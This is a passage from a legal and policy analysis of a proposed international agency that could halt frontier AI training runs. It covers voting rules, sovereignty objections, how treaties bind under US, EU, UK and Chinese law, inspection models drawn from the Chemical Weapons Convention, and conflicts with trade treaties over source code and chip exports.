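Majority confirmation suits emergencies better than a veto, because the state whose developers are causing the alarm can't block the measure alone. A veto makes ratification by the great powers more plausible, but it leaves the agency weakest in the states where most frontier training takes place. A compromise would require the state hosting the training run to abstain from the vote, though the United States and China would probably see that as losing the veto when they most wanted it.

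Neither version of the power specifies whether the agency's head can make the same 30-day change again on day 31. Without a ban on renewal, the head could keep the change in force permanently by repeating it.

### The sovereignty objection

The US government objects to any such power. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, put its case to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. His argument, assembled from the quotations in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* and Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026), runs roughly as follows:

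1. The representatives a people elects should make its laws on AI, in the United States and elsewhere.
2. A "global regulator" would take that job away from them.
3. The United States already keeps frontier development safe. It works with developers on testing, coordinates the repair of software vulnerabilities and can use existing law against harmful uses.
4. There is therefore no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structures", and international dialogue must not drift in that direction.

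Many people who want an AI agreement would accept the first step. The second depends on the voting rule. A 15-member council could impose a limit that the United States had voted against, but under the draft by Scher and colleagues, such a limit could last no more than 30 days. Kratsios's objection would be stronger for states that had no vote on the 15-member council.

The third step looks weakest, because all the measures he listed operate inside the United States. Congress could not stop a dangerous training run in another country by legislating. An American government might welcome an agency that could order such a run to stop, but it would have to accept the same power over runs at home.

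Kratsios has held this position since at least September 2025, when he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated the point in Delhi the following February, saying that bureaucratic oversight would hold back adoption, as The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported. The administration is still open to weaker forms of cooperation. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), and officials were still discussing with allies joint responses to certain security threats.

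In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue against binding limits mostly on strategic grounds. They claim that the United States leads in AI and that its security depends on staying ahead. In their view, binding limits would slow it down, while authoritarian states would refuse to join or would sign and cheat, so rivals could catch up. They favor dialogue on safety but consider formal constraints foolish.

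This argument depends on whether rivals would comply. If an agency could verify that China had stopped too, a mutual halt would not necessarily end the United States' lead, but Kratsios's objection would remain. McBride and Thierer doubt that verification is possible, because inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code that companies and governments want to keep secret. They also expect training to become cheap enough for many more countries to afford. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, assume that frontier training will continue to need thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can find and count. They concede that enforcement could become much harder if a new training method needed fewer chips.

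McBride and Thierer cite China's refusal to endorse a non-binding text on military AI as evidence that it would stay out. China's position is now more open than that suggests. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, and The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion piece by a technology-policy adviser, notes that China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Neither that stance nor the proposal commits China to obeying a halt order, and a government can support UN oversight partly because it expects that oversight to be weak.

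Two of their other points bear more directly on sovereignty. They argue that people disagree about what "safe" or "fair" AI means even within one country, so nations could hardly agree on it. That would be a serious problem for a treaty on the values AI systems should follow, but less so for a compute cap or a halt triggered when a model fails a specified test. They also warn that limits on AI could restrict speech and knowledge, and that other countries might press the United States to give up some First Amendment protection. This concern applies much more to a ban on publishing research than to a pause in training. The MIRI drafts nevertheless put compute thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research under the same emergency power. The Montreal Protocol's example would suggest separating them, with quick decisions on numerical limits and ratification for new kinds of prohibited activity.

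### Consent to a procedure

Supporters of binding decisions reply that a state uses its sovereignty when it agrees to a procedure, even if it later loses a vote. The classic authority is a 1923 case on the Kiel Canal. Germany had refused passage to the *Wimbledon*, a steamship carrying munitions to Poland, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's world court, rejected Germany's appeal to sovereignty and held that the right to make such commitments is itself an attribute of sovereignty. (Germany had not had much choice about Versailles, which makes the case a slightly awkward one for admirers of consent.)

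The United States has agreed to be bound by majority decisions before. The Senate voted 83 to 0 in 1988 to approve the Montreal Protocol, which included a procedure for making binding adjustments by vote. But the Senate was consenting to a narrow power over a list of industrial chemicals, and the original voting rule gave extra weight to the countries that used most of them. It doesn't follow that a legislature can meaningfully consent to whatever an AI agency may decide about a technology that will have changed greatly in five years. The argument from consent is stronger when the agency's power is narrower.

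This procedure has met more resistance under the health regulations, where amendments bind any state that does not reject them in time. In June 2024, WHO members adopted amendments that created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help carry out the regulations. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject them, under a ten-month deadline that the United States had proposed in 2022. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July, although it had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, because they could otherwise still have bound it.

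The United States used the objection procedure to reject amendments to the WHO's International Health Regulations, so the amendments did not bind it. This legal protection did not settle the political dispute. American officials said that the changes would expand the WHO's role in emergencies and threaten national sovereignty, even though its emergency recommendations remained non-binding under the new text. A government that objects this strongly to non-binding recommendations will not be reassured by an agency that can issue binding decisions. An objection procedure would also weaken an agreement on frontier AI, because the United States is the state most likely to opt out and has many of the leading developers.

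Negotiators of the WHO Pandemic Agreement tried to address fears that the agency could override national governments. The agreement denies the WHO's secretariat any authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies, or to require specific actions such as lockdowns or vaccine mandates. In May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full assembly adopted it the next day. The disclaimer may have helped win those votes, but the United States, which had left the negotiations in January, did not return.

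An AI agreement could not copy that disclaimer and keep halt orders, because an order to stop a training run for 90 days requires a state to take a specific action. The drafters could still promise that the agency would not write national statutes or instruct companies directly, and let state A choose how to carry out the halt. That would meet some of the concern about legislation, but A would still have to stop the run.

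### The power a halt order needs

International institutions move slowly. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, observed after the Council's 2025 debate that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams". The Indian Express piece gives the example of UN cybersecurity experts, who first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms of state behaviour. It concludes that such a long consensus process cannot keep up with AI.

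A training run can finish long before an agency's decision takes effect. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At the same rate, 16,000 of them would reach 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in a week. Frontier runs use far more computation and can last months, but many could finish within the six months that an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol normally takes to come into force. The three months for an aviation standard would also be too long.

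A halt order therefore has to bind A on the day it arrives, without ratification or a right to object. This power is stronger than any in the table, but narrower, because each order affects one run for a limited time. States can use the slower procedures to settle in advance what justifies an order. They could ratify the agency's power to halt runs and the maximum length of a halt, then use Montreal-style votes to update the tests and compute thresholds that trigger a halt.

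The pause power in the MIRI drafts has no time limit and does not require the council's confirmation. Adding the 30-day rule from the threshold power would improve it. In the example, the agency would stop the run at once, and the council would have a month to decide whether the remaining 60 days were justified.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers another voting rule. When a party requests a surprise inspection of another's territory, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote against it within 12 hours. A halt could stay in force under a similar rule, so states that wanted to lift it would need a three-quarters majority. No party has requested one of these inspections, so the rule has not been tested against a powerful state.

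An agency that could only recommend halting a training run might still stop some runs. If A's law allowed a minister to suspend training, A could order a halt the same day the agency recommended it. The United States has not ruled out coordination of that kind, which would leave the final decision with A. But A would have no international obligation to invoke against B's rights under the trade treaty, and C could not complain if the minister let the run continue.

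## National constitutions and statutes

If the agency ordered the 90-day halt and State A's courts refused to enforce it, A would have breached the agreement, but the developer could lawfully continue training. This is because international law determines whether A has breached the agreement, while A's national law determines whether the developer must stop.

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its national law to justify failing to perform a treaty, whether the obstacle is a missing statute, a court ruling or the constitution itself. Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a state that joined a treaty in violation of its own rules on who may make treaties. The rule must be of fundamental importance, and the violation must be "manifest", meaning obvious to any other state acting normally and in good faith.

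States rarely escape a treaty by arguing that their own law required further approval. In 1975 the heads of state of Nigeria and Cameroon signed a declaration on their maritime boundary, and Nigeria later argued that its constitution had required further approval. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2002. It held that a limit on a head of state's authority is not "manifest", as Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires, unless the state has at least properly publicised it, and that states do not have to keep up with each other's constitutional law. Article 46 would not help a government that had promised something its constitution forbids, such as letting inspectors read a company's code without a warrant, because the article covers only domestic rules on making treaties.

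National courts start from their own constitution, which determines whether a treaty counts as law and what happens if a statute contradicts it.

### Treaties in American courts

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", which state judges must follow even when their own state's law conflicts. Since 1829, however, the Supreme Court has distinguished between self-executing treaties, which courts can enforce directly, and treaties that courts cannot enforce until Congress passes a statute. If the agreement were self-executing, a halt order would be enforceable in California as soon as two-thirds of the Senate had approved the agreement and the President had ratified it.

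In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that American courts did not have to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice, although it agreed that the judgment bound the United States internationally. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican, to death for murder, but the police had never told him that he could contact his consulate, as a 1963 treaty required. In 2004 the international court ruled that the United States had to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans, including his, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Each UN member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the Supreme Court majority read those words as a promise of future action by Congress and the President. It held that Bush could not turn the promise into law by himself, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

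A halt order would be in much the same position, since an international body would issue it under a treaty that the Senate had already approved. The agreement could give halt orders direct effect in national courts, but the Senate could undo this by declaring the agreement non-self-executing, as it often does. Most American lawyers also think that a treaty cannot create a federal crime or spend public money without a statute. The Senate insisted on the point about money when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *U.S. Senate's Conditions to Ratification of the CWC*, 1997). Another of its conditions requires the President to submit every amendment to the Senate as a treaty. A Senate that kept to this practice would be unlikely to accept the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would let the agency's council amend the agreement alone.

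### Decisions made after ratification

A federal appeals court in Washington dealt with a closer parallel two years before *Medellín*. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to end production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, except for uses they accepted as critical. Judge Randolph (2006) recounts in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* that they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced, and the rest was to come from stocks. An earlier decision of the parties permitted new production only where stocks were insufficient.

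The Environmental Protection Agency then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, although American stocks seemed at least as large as the whole year's allowance. An environmental group sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act required the agency to follow the Protocol, and therefore the parties' decisions under it.

The court ruled against the group, holding that the decisions were not "law" that it could enforce. If they were, Randolph reasoned, either Congress had given an international body the power to make law or the parties had amended a treaty without the Senate's consent. He avoided that constitutional problem by reading the Protocol as a continuing political commitment. He gave the example of a treaty with Germany and France on saving fuel, after which the three governments met and agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. In his view, nobody would say that this agreement had changed the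 limit on American highways.

Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international-law blog a week after the ruling, reported that commentators were especially interested in the court's suggestion that binding decisions would be unconstitutional. A later case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2017), treats that suggestion as dicta, or remarks unnecessary to the decision. This seems right, because the court interpreted one statute and one vaguely worded treaty article, and Judge Harry Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the holding was narrow.

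The ruling also suggests how Congress could make later decisions under an agreement binding. When Congress wrote the Protocol into the Clean Air Act, it defined the Protocol to include the "adjustments" that the parties adopt without ratification. Both sides accepted that the decisions on critical uses were not adjustments. Congress could similarly define an AI agreement to include halt orders, although the Supreme Court is not known to have ruled on how far Congress may adopt an international body's future decisions.

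Congress has been wary of letting later changes to a treaty automatically change American law. In 1998 it tied the methyl bromide phase-out to the Montreal Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and barred the Environmental Protection Agency from setting a stricter one. If Congress fixed an AI agreement's compute threshold in the same way, American law would become less strict than the agreement as soon as the agreement's council lowered the threshold.

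### Later statutes and constitutional limits

A self-executing treaty has the same rank as a federal statute, and American courts apply whichever is later if they conflict. An ordinary majority in Congress can therefore override a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate approved. In 1986 the International Court of Justice told the United States to stop supporting the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government, but Congress approved more money for them. Edwards recounts in the Randolph case that American citizens living in Nicaragua sued and lost, because the UN Charter could not override a later statute. The United States still had its obligation to Nicaragua. A would be in the same situation if Congress repealed the halt power during the 90 days.

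Neither a treaty nor a statute can override the US Constitution. *Reid v. Covert* (1957) concerned a civilian who had killed her husband, an American serviceman, at an air base in England. An agreement with Britain let American military courts try such cases, but the Supreme Court held that a military court could not try her. Four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation could free the government from constitutional limits. International inspectors would therefore have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes.

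*Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman pregnant by Bond's husband, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. All nine justices rejected the conviction, six because Congress had not clearly meant to reach such a local crime and three because they thought the law was unconstitutional as applied to her. A $10 billion training run is not local in this sense, and Congress could regulate it under its ordinary power over commerce. The case is relevant to an AI statute mainly for how it is drafted. If Congress wanted halt orders to cover a university's small post-training run, it would be wise to say so explicitly.

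Presidents also make executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress approved some of these, including NAFTA, by majority vote in both houses, and an AI agreement could take that route. A President acting alone can do less. Randolph accepted that the executive may agree to limit its own behaviour, within existing statutes and treaties. A President could therefore promise Xi Jinping to share the government's test results, but could not use such a promise to make a company stop training AI models.

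### State laws on frontier AI

An agreement would also interact with US state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers the period up to June 2026 and finds that California, New York and Illinois have all approved laws on frontier developers. These laws require developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find. None requires developers to be able to shut their models down completely. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required this, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

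Most of these duties are compatible with a halt, since a developer can publish its safety framework while its training run is suspended. Confidentiality is more likely to cause conflict. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, but the agreement might require them to keep the agency's findings secret for longer. Illinois also requires outside evaluation, which could conflict with the agreement if the agency accepted only evaluators it had chosen.

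An implementing law passed by Congress would override any conflicting state rule. A non-self-executing treaty would not do so by itself, which is why Texas's procedural rules still applied in *Medellín*. An executive agreement, however, can sometimes override state law without an implementing law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe in the Nazi era, because it interfered with the President's agreements on compensating victims. The Court later stressed in *Medellín* that this line of cases concerned the settlement of claims, so relying on it for AI would be risky.

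The Trump administration already opposes many of the state laws. According to CSIS, an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would displace them. If Congress passed such a framework before the law implementing an AI agreement, the implementing law would prevail as the later statute. If the framework came second and barred federal officials from restricting training, American courts would apply it instead of the agreement.

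### The European Union

EU law prevails over a member state's statutes, even later ones. After Italy nationalised its electricity industry in 1962, Flaminio Costa, a lawyer with shares in one of the companies, refused to pay a small electricity bill and argued that the nationalisation violated the treaty founding the European Economic Community. The Italian government thought that an Italian judge had to apply the Italian statute. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the Court of Justice held that national law could not override law made under the treaty, whatever its date. Under this principle, known as the primacy of EU law, a member state's parliament could not cancel an EU rule on training runs in the way that Congress could cancel an American one.

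Treaties that the EU concludes bind its institutions and its member states. They rank above ordinary EU legislation, so an AI agreement would prevail over the AI Act, but below the EU's founding treaties and fundamental rights, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Kadi* for measures that carry out Security Council decisions. The Court can also check a planned agreement before the EU joins it, and in 2014 it blocked the EU's accession to the European Convention on Human Rights this way. Asking for such an opinion on halt orders would take time but would be better than losing a case after ratification.

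European courts are also more willing than American ones to apply decisions that a treaty body makes later. *Sevince* (1990) concerned a Turkish worker whom the Netherlands had refused a residence permit. He relied on decisions of a council set up by an agreement between Turkey and the European Economic Community. The Court of Justice held that the decisions formed part of Community law and that individuals could rely on their clear and unconditional terms in court. An American judge following *NRDC v. EPA* would probably have treated the decisions as only political commitments. However, the council's decisions gave rights to workers, and a court would be more reluctant to let a halt order impose duties and fines on a company without legislation.

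The EU might not be able to conclude the agreement alone. It has exclusive power over treaties that could affect its common rules, including much of what the AI Act covers, but national security remains each member's responsibility. If the agreement dealt with both, the EU and all 27 members would probably have to ratify it. The EU's trade agreement with Canada followed this procedure, and governments applied most of it provisionally from 2017 while national parliaments were still debating it.

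Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepts the primacy of EU law only within limits. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice approved the European Central Bank's (ECB) purchases of government bonds. In May 2020 the German court found that ruling so poorly reasoned that it exceeded the Court of Justice's powers and did not bind Germany. The Bundesbank would have to stop taking part in the purchases after three months unless the ECB showed that they were proportionate. The ECB supplied its reasons through the Bundesbank, the German parliament accepted them and the purchases continued.

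The dispute never led to open disobedience, but a developer that wanted to challenge a halt could use the German court's test, which is whether a European body has stayed within the powers that the German parliament agreed to transfer. An agency that could pause training for as long as it liked, on grounds it chose itself, would invite such a challenge. Its power would be easier to defend if pauses had a maximum length and the permitted grounds were listed.

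The EU's AI Act contains no power to stop a training run, and it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test it and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, but that the shutdown provision in California's S.B. 1047 went well beyond anything considered in the negotiations on the AI Act.

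### Britain and China

In the United Kingdom, the government makes treaties but must normally lay them before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. The House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly. Even a ratified treaty gives ministers no power over companies until Parliament legislates, as it did for chemical weapons in 1996. An Act implementing the AI agreement could be short, but a later Parliament could repeal it.

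The United Nations Act 1946 lets British ministers carry out Security Council measures short of force by order, without a new Act of Parliament. Courts still limit this power. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the Supreme Court quashed orders freezing the assets of terrorism suspects, partly because ministers had gone further than the Council required and partly because one man had no effective way to challenge his listing. Parliament could create a similar power to carry out the AI agency's decisions, and courts would probably review its use as closely.

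The Chinese constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to approve important treaties, but it does not specify whether a treaty prevails over a statute. Some statutes settle this question for their own subject. Under the Civil Procedure Law, for example, treaties prevail over the law's own rules for cases with a foreign element, except where China has made a reservation.

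China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 sets more general conditions. Article 30 provides that China will perform its treaties in good faith and that those treaties must not contravene the constitution. Article 31 requires the state to implement them, but implementation must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. A Chinese official could cite Article 31 to justify refusing a halt or an inspection. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, the refusal would still be a breach unless the agreement itself allowed it.

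China might still be able to carry out a halt. It implements the Chemical Weapons Convention partly through regulations that the State Council, its cabinet, first issued in 1995. The government might also stop a developer much faster than Congress could legislate. But other parties would want published rules for AI, because they could not easily check a private instruction to a company.

### The law for chemical-weapons inspectors

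American law has a model for letting international inspectors into private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most intrusive verification system of any arms control treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), and extends it to civilian plants. Congress implemented the convention with an act that gives officials domestic authority to carry it out and sets penalties for companies and individuals.

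The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. The executive order that carried it out, reproduced in the U.S. Code, followed in June 1999. Early in this period, Amy Smithson pointed out in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the United States was not in full compliance. The chemical industry had accepted the inspections but had no guidelines for reporting its data. Several successive frontier AI training runs could be completed during a delay of that length.

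The act bars inspectors from entering any site without authorisation from the US National Authority, a role it assigned to the State Department (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) reproduces the text). The government gives the company written notice, and an FBI agent accompanies every inspection. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not take part, presumably to keep an arms control inspection from becoming a general audit.

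The owner can refuse entry for any reason or none. The government must then obtain a warrant, and the U.S. Code provides for two kinds:

- For a routine inspection, a judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government shows that the site is subject to inspection and was chosen under the convention's procedures. It does not have to suspect the company of anything. Many kinds of plant can receive only one routine inspection a year.
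- For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal search warrant. It must show probable cause and describe the place and the things to be searched or seized.

The first kind follows a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *Marshall v. Barlow's*, which held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner objects but can obtain one by showing a neutral plan of inspection. It is unlawful to wilfully obstruct an authorised inspection.

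The U.S. act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention protects trade secrets. The public cannot obtain a company's confidential information under freedom-of-information law, but *22 USC 6744* still requires the government to give it to international inspectors when the convention calls for it. The U.S. Code defines this information to include plant designs, technology and operating methods. Inspectors may not examine research data unless the convention requires it. An AI agreement would have to require this access expressly, because much of what a frontier developer holds is research data.

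If an inspector leaks or takes a secret, the company can sue the United States. It must give a year's notice and produce initial evidence, after which the government has to disprove the claim. The Bureau of Industry and Security's text shows that Congress wanted to recover what the government paid out. The law directs the government to impose sanctions for at least ten years on the foreigner responsible, and for at least five on a foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak. Promising the same compensation for AI would be much more expensive, because a leaked file of model parameters could cost a developer billions, and sanctions on an inspector would not recover that. Without some promise of compensation, though, developers would have a strong reason to lobby against an AI law.

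### The President's power to refuse

The U.S. Code also lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The convention contains no such power. Under Article IX, as set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, each party "shall permit" a challenge inspection. The executive council can cancel one by a three-quarters vote, but only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The country under inspection may not take part in that decision.

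The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for national constitutional limits. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a state must provide access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival and allow as much access as it can, taking into account constitutional rules on property and searches. It can protect national security by covering equipment, logging off computers or letting inspectors choose a sample of buildings. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

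The warrant rules therefore fit the convention reasonably well. If a judge refused a warrant, the United States could offer other evidence and might still comply. A President who turned the inspectors away altogether would breach the convention without breaking American law. While the bill was still before Congress, Smithson argued in Issues in Science and Technology that the language allowing this "directly contradicts" the American obligation. It is probably fairer to say the act permits a breach, since a President could use the power only to negotiate limits on access, or never use it.

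The ban on sending samples abroad is harder to reconcile with the convention because it leaves the President no choice. The convention allows inspectors to analyse samples away from the site. Smithson thought they would rarely need to, but that such tests could be crucial for establishing whether a country had cheated. She also predicted that other countries would copy the American exemptions. Her prediction about refusals is untested because no country has yet requested a challenge inspection.

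With such an exemption, a President could refuse nearly any inspection of a frontier AI developer's code on the grounds that it might threaten national security, because these developers sell to armed forces and intelligence agencies. An agreement could instead copy the convention's limits on access, for example by letting inspectors read code on the developer's own machines with unrelated military work removed. It should also require parties to show that their implementing law contains no general power to refuse inspections.

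### The halt order if State A is the United States

Before the agency could stop the run in the example, Congress would need to have passed a statute that did most of the following:

- make it unlawful to continue a covered training run after an official halt order, with civil and criminal penalties;
- require a named official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, to issue that order within a day of the agency's decision, if the decision meets conditions listed in the statute;
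- let a federal court enforce the order by injunction within hours;
- provide an administrative warrant for the code inspection;
- protect trade secrets and displace conflicting state laws.

The second item is the most delicate. If the official could refuse, the statute would permit a breach, as the chemical-weapons act does. If the official had no choice, the developer would cite *NRDC v. EPA* and argue that Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body. The government's best answer would be that Congress itself had set the 90-day maximum, the kinds of training run that could be halted and the tests for halting them, leaving the agency to find whether a particular run met those tests. Since the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court has let Congress make legal duties depend on the President's findings. Making them depend on an international body's findings would be harder to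 defend, but still defensible.

The chemical-weapons act would be a poor model for the code warrant if Congress copied it unchanged, because its criminal warrant requires evidence that somebody has violated the act. In the example, the developer started the run lawfully, and the agency may have halted it only because a test revealed a dangerous capability. A judge would then have no probable cause to believe that anyone had violated the law. Congress should let the government obtain an administrative warrant by showing that the agency had issued a valid order and that the code was relevant to it.

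The developer might also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids taking private property for public use without payment. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a 90-day halt would probably not be one.

Existing law offers weak substitutes. The President has emergency powers over foreign-owned property, which could cover this developer because its owner is from B. To use them, he would have to declare an emergency with a substantial source abroad, and they would be of little use against an American-owned developer. Export controls, which the government used in June 2026 to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, mainly restrict who may receive a technology, not whether a company may develop it.

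### The halt order if State A is an EU member

If A were an EU member, the simplest instrument would be an EU regulation, which applies to companies without a national statute. The regulation would have to extend the AI Act to cover training before a model reaches the market, or stand as a separate law on such training. It could let the Commission order a halt when the agency did and fine a developer that continued. The Commission could also give the developer reasons for the order, which a court could review.

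EU competition law provides a model for AI inspections. When a company resists a search, the European Commission needs the help of national police, and in many member states a judge must authorise this. The judge checks that the Commission's decision is genuine and that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot reconsider whether the inspection was necessary. The same rule for AI would give the developer a hearing before a local judge without letting national courts reconsider the agency's decision to inspect.

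A regulation of this kind could easily take two years to pass. Until then A would depend on its own law, and it would probably be free to legislate on training because the AI Act excludes development work. How much legislation A needs would depend on which country it is. Under the Dutch constitution, certain treaty provisions and certain decisions of international institutions take priority over statutes once the government has published them. A Dutch court might therefore set aside a statute that obstructed the halt, though it would still want a Dutch law before punishing the developer for ignoring a halt. In Germany a treaty normally has the rank of a federal statute, so parliament would have to pass an act approving the agreement and also legislate to give clear powers to the official who was to stop the training run.

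## Trade and investment treaties

A national law that lets State A stop the training run and inspect the code does not change A's treaty promises to State B. Inspecting the code may breach a treaty ban on demanding source code. Refusing to sell chips to states outside the AI agreement may breach World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, and the developer's owner may bring a claim over the halt.

### Demands for source code

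Software companies have long feared that governments would demand their code and pass it to local rivals. Article 19.16 of USMCA, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, bars a party from requiring access to source code owned by a person of another party as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) counts the ban among the digital chapter's most important binding commitments. Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) objects that it limits governments' ability to regulate AI systems and other software.

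If the treaty between A and B copies this article, whether the ban applies depends on who owns the training code. The ban applies if the parent company in B holds the rights, but not if the developer does, because the developer is a company in A and the code would then belong to a person of A.

The ban covers only access that A makes a condition of using or selling the software. An order that barred the developer from resuming training until inspectors had read the code would impose such a condition. A separate duty to hand over the code, backed by a fine, arguably would not, because the developer could pay the fine and keep using its code.

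Even where the ban applies, a party's regulator or court may still obtain code for a specific investigation or inspection, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. An inspection after a halt order fits this exception well because it concerns a single training run. But the code must go to a regulatory body "of a Party", and the agency is not one. A's own regulator should therefore demand the code and bring in the agency's staff as experts bound to secrecy. B could object that the exception doesn't mention international experts, but a tribunal would probably care more about whether the secrets were safe.

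The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would be harder to defend, because developers would have to submit all their training code before every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and a demand that applies to everyone is hard to call specific. The agency could also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved during training. Article 19.16 probably does not cover these, because they are files of numbers. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible result of USMCA's current review. Such a letter could also confirm that a regulator may bring international inspectors.

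Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, uses the text of the earlier Trans-Pacific Partnership. That text, quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015), covers only "mass-market software" and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Developers do not sell their training code to the mass market, so inspecting it would probably fall outside the article. This narrow scope helps a frontier AI agreement, because the article has no general exception for regulatory inspections.

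Some recent American agreements go further. Article 3.4 of The White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to give access to source code "or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. That phrase could easily include model parameters and training methods. The exception for inspections mentions only source code and algorithms, so Malaysia could have more trouble justifying a demand for a model's parameters than one for its code.

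It is unclear whether this agreement will ever apply. IDN Financials' *Malaysia Is the First Country to Cancel the US Tariff Agreement* says that a US Supreme Court ruling against the reciprocal tariffs removed the agreement's economic value. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements*, an industry survey from August 2026, still lists it among ten concluded agreements of this type. A government that alleges a breach of one of these agreements generally seeks consultations first and then acts under its own law, so a dispute over an inspection would more likely end in tariffs than in a judgment.

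### Refusing chips to non-parties

Both MIRI drafts presume approval for AI chip sales between parties and denial for sales to buyers in non-parties. This seems to breach two rules in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods. Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country must give it to like goods bound for every other member. Article XI prohibits restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes, and a licence that officials normally refuse is such a restriction.

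In 1988, a GATT panel ruled on a chip agreement between two leading producers, Japan and the United States. Japan had promised to stop its manufacturers from selling chips below cost, including in third countries. No Japanese law compelled the manufacturers to comply, but officials monitored their costs and prices and pressed them to do so. The European Economic Community, which was not a party to the agreement, complained that its buyers were paying more, and the panel found that the officials' pressure amounted to an illegal export restriction. A chip embargo led by the United States and China would restrict third countries' supplies much more severely.

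The draft from If Anyone Builds It also bars sales of other advanced chips to non-parties unless the agency authorises them. It defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre or newer processes, which would include the processors in most phones and laptops. This part of the embargo would be the hardest for a party to justify, because it covers so many products that nobody uses to train frontier models.

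The natural defence is Article XX(b), which allows measures necessary to protect human life or health. In a 2001 case about France's ban on asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government could choose its own level of protection and rely on respected scientific opinion even if most scientists disagreed. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. A panel might accept preventing extinction as a legitimate aim, though the evidence for this risk consists of forecasts, whereas asbestos had already killed many people. It would then ask whether a milder measure, such as selling chips that the agency could monitor in B, would protect people equally well.

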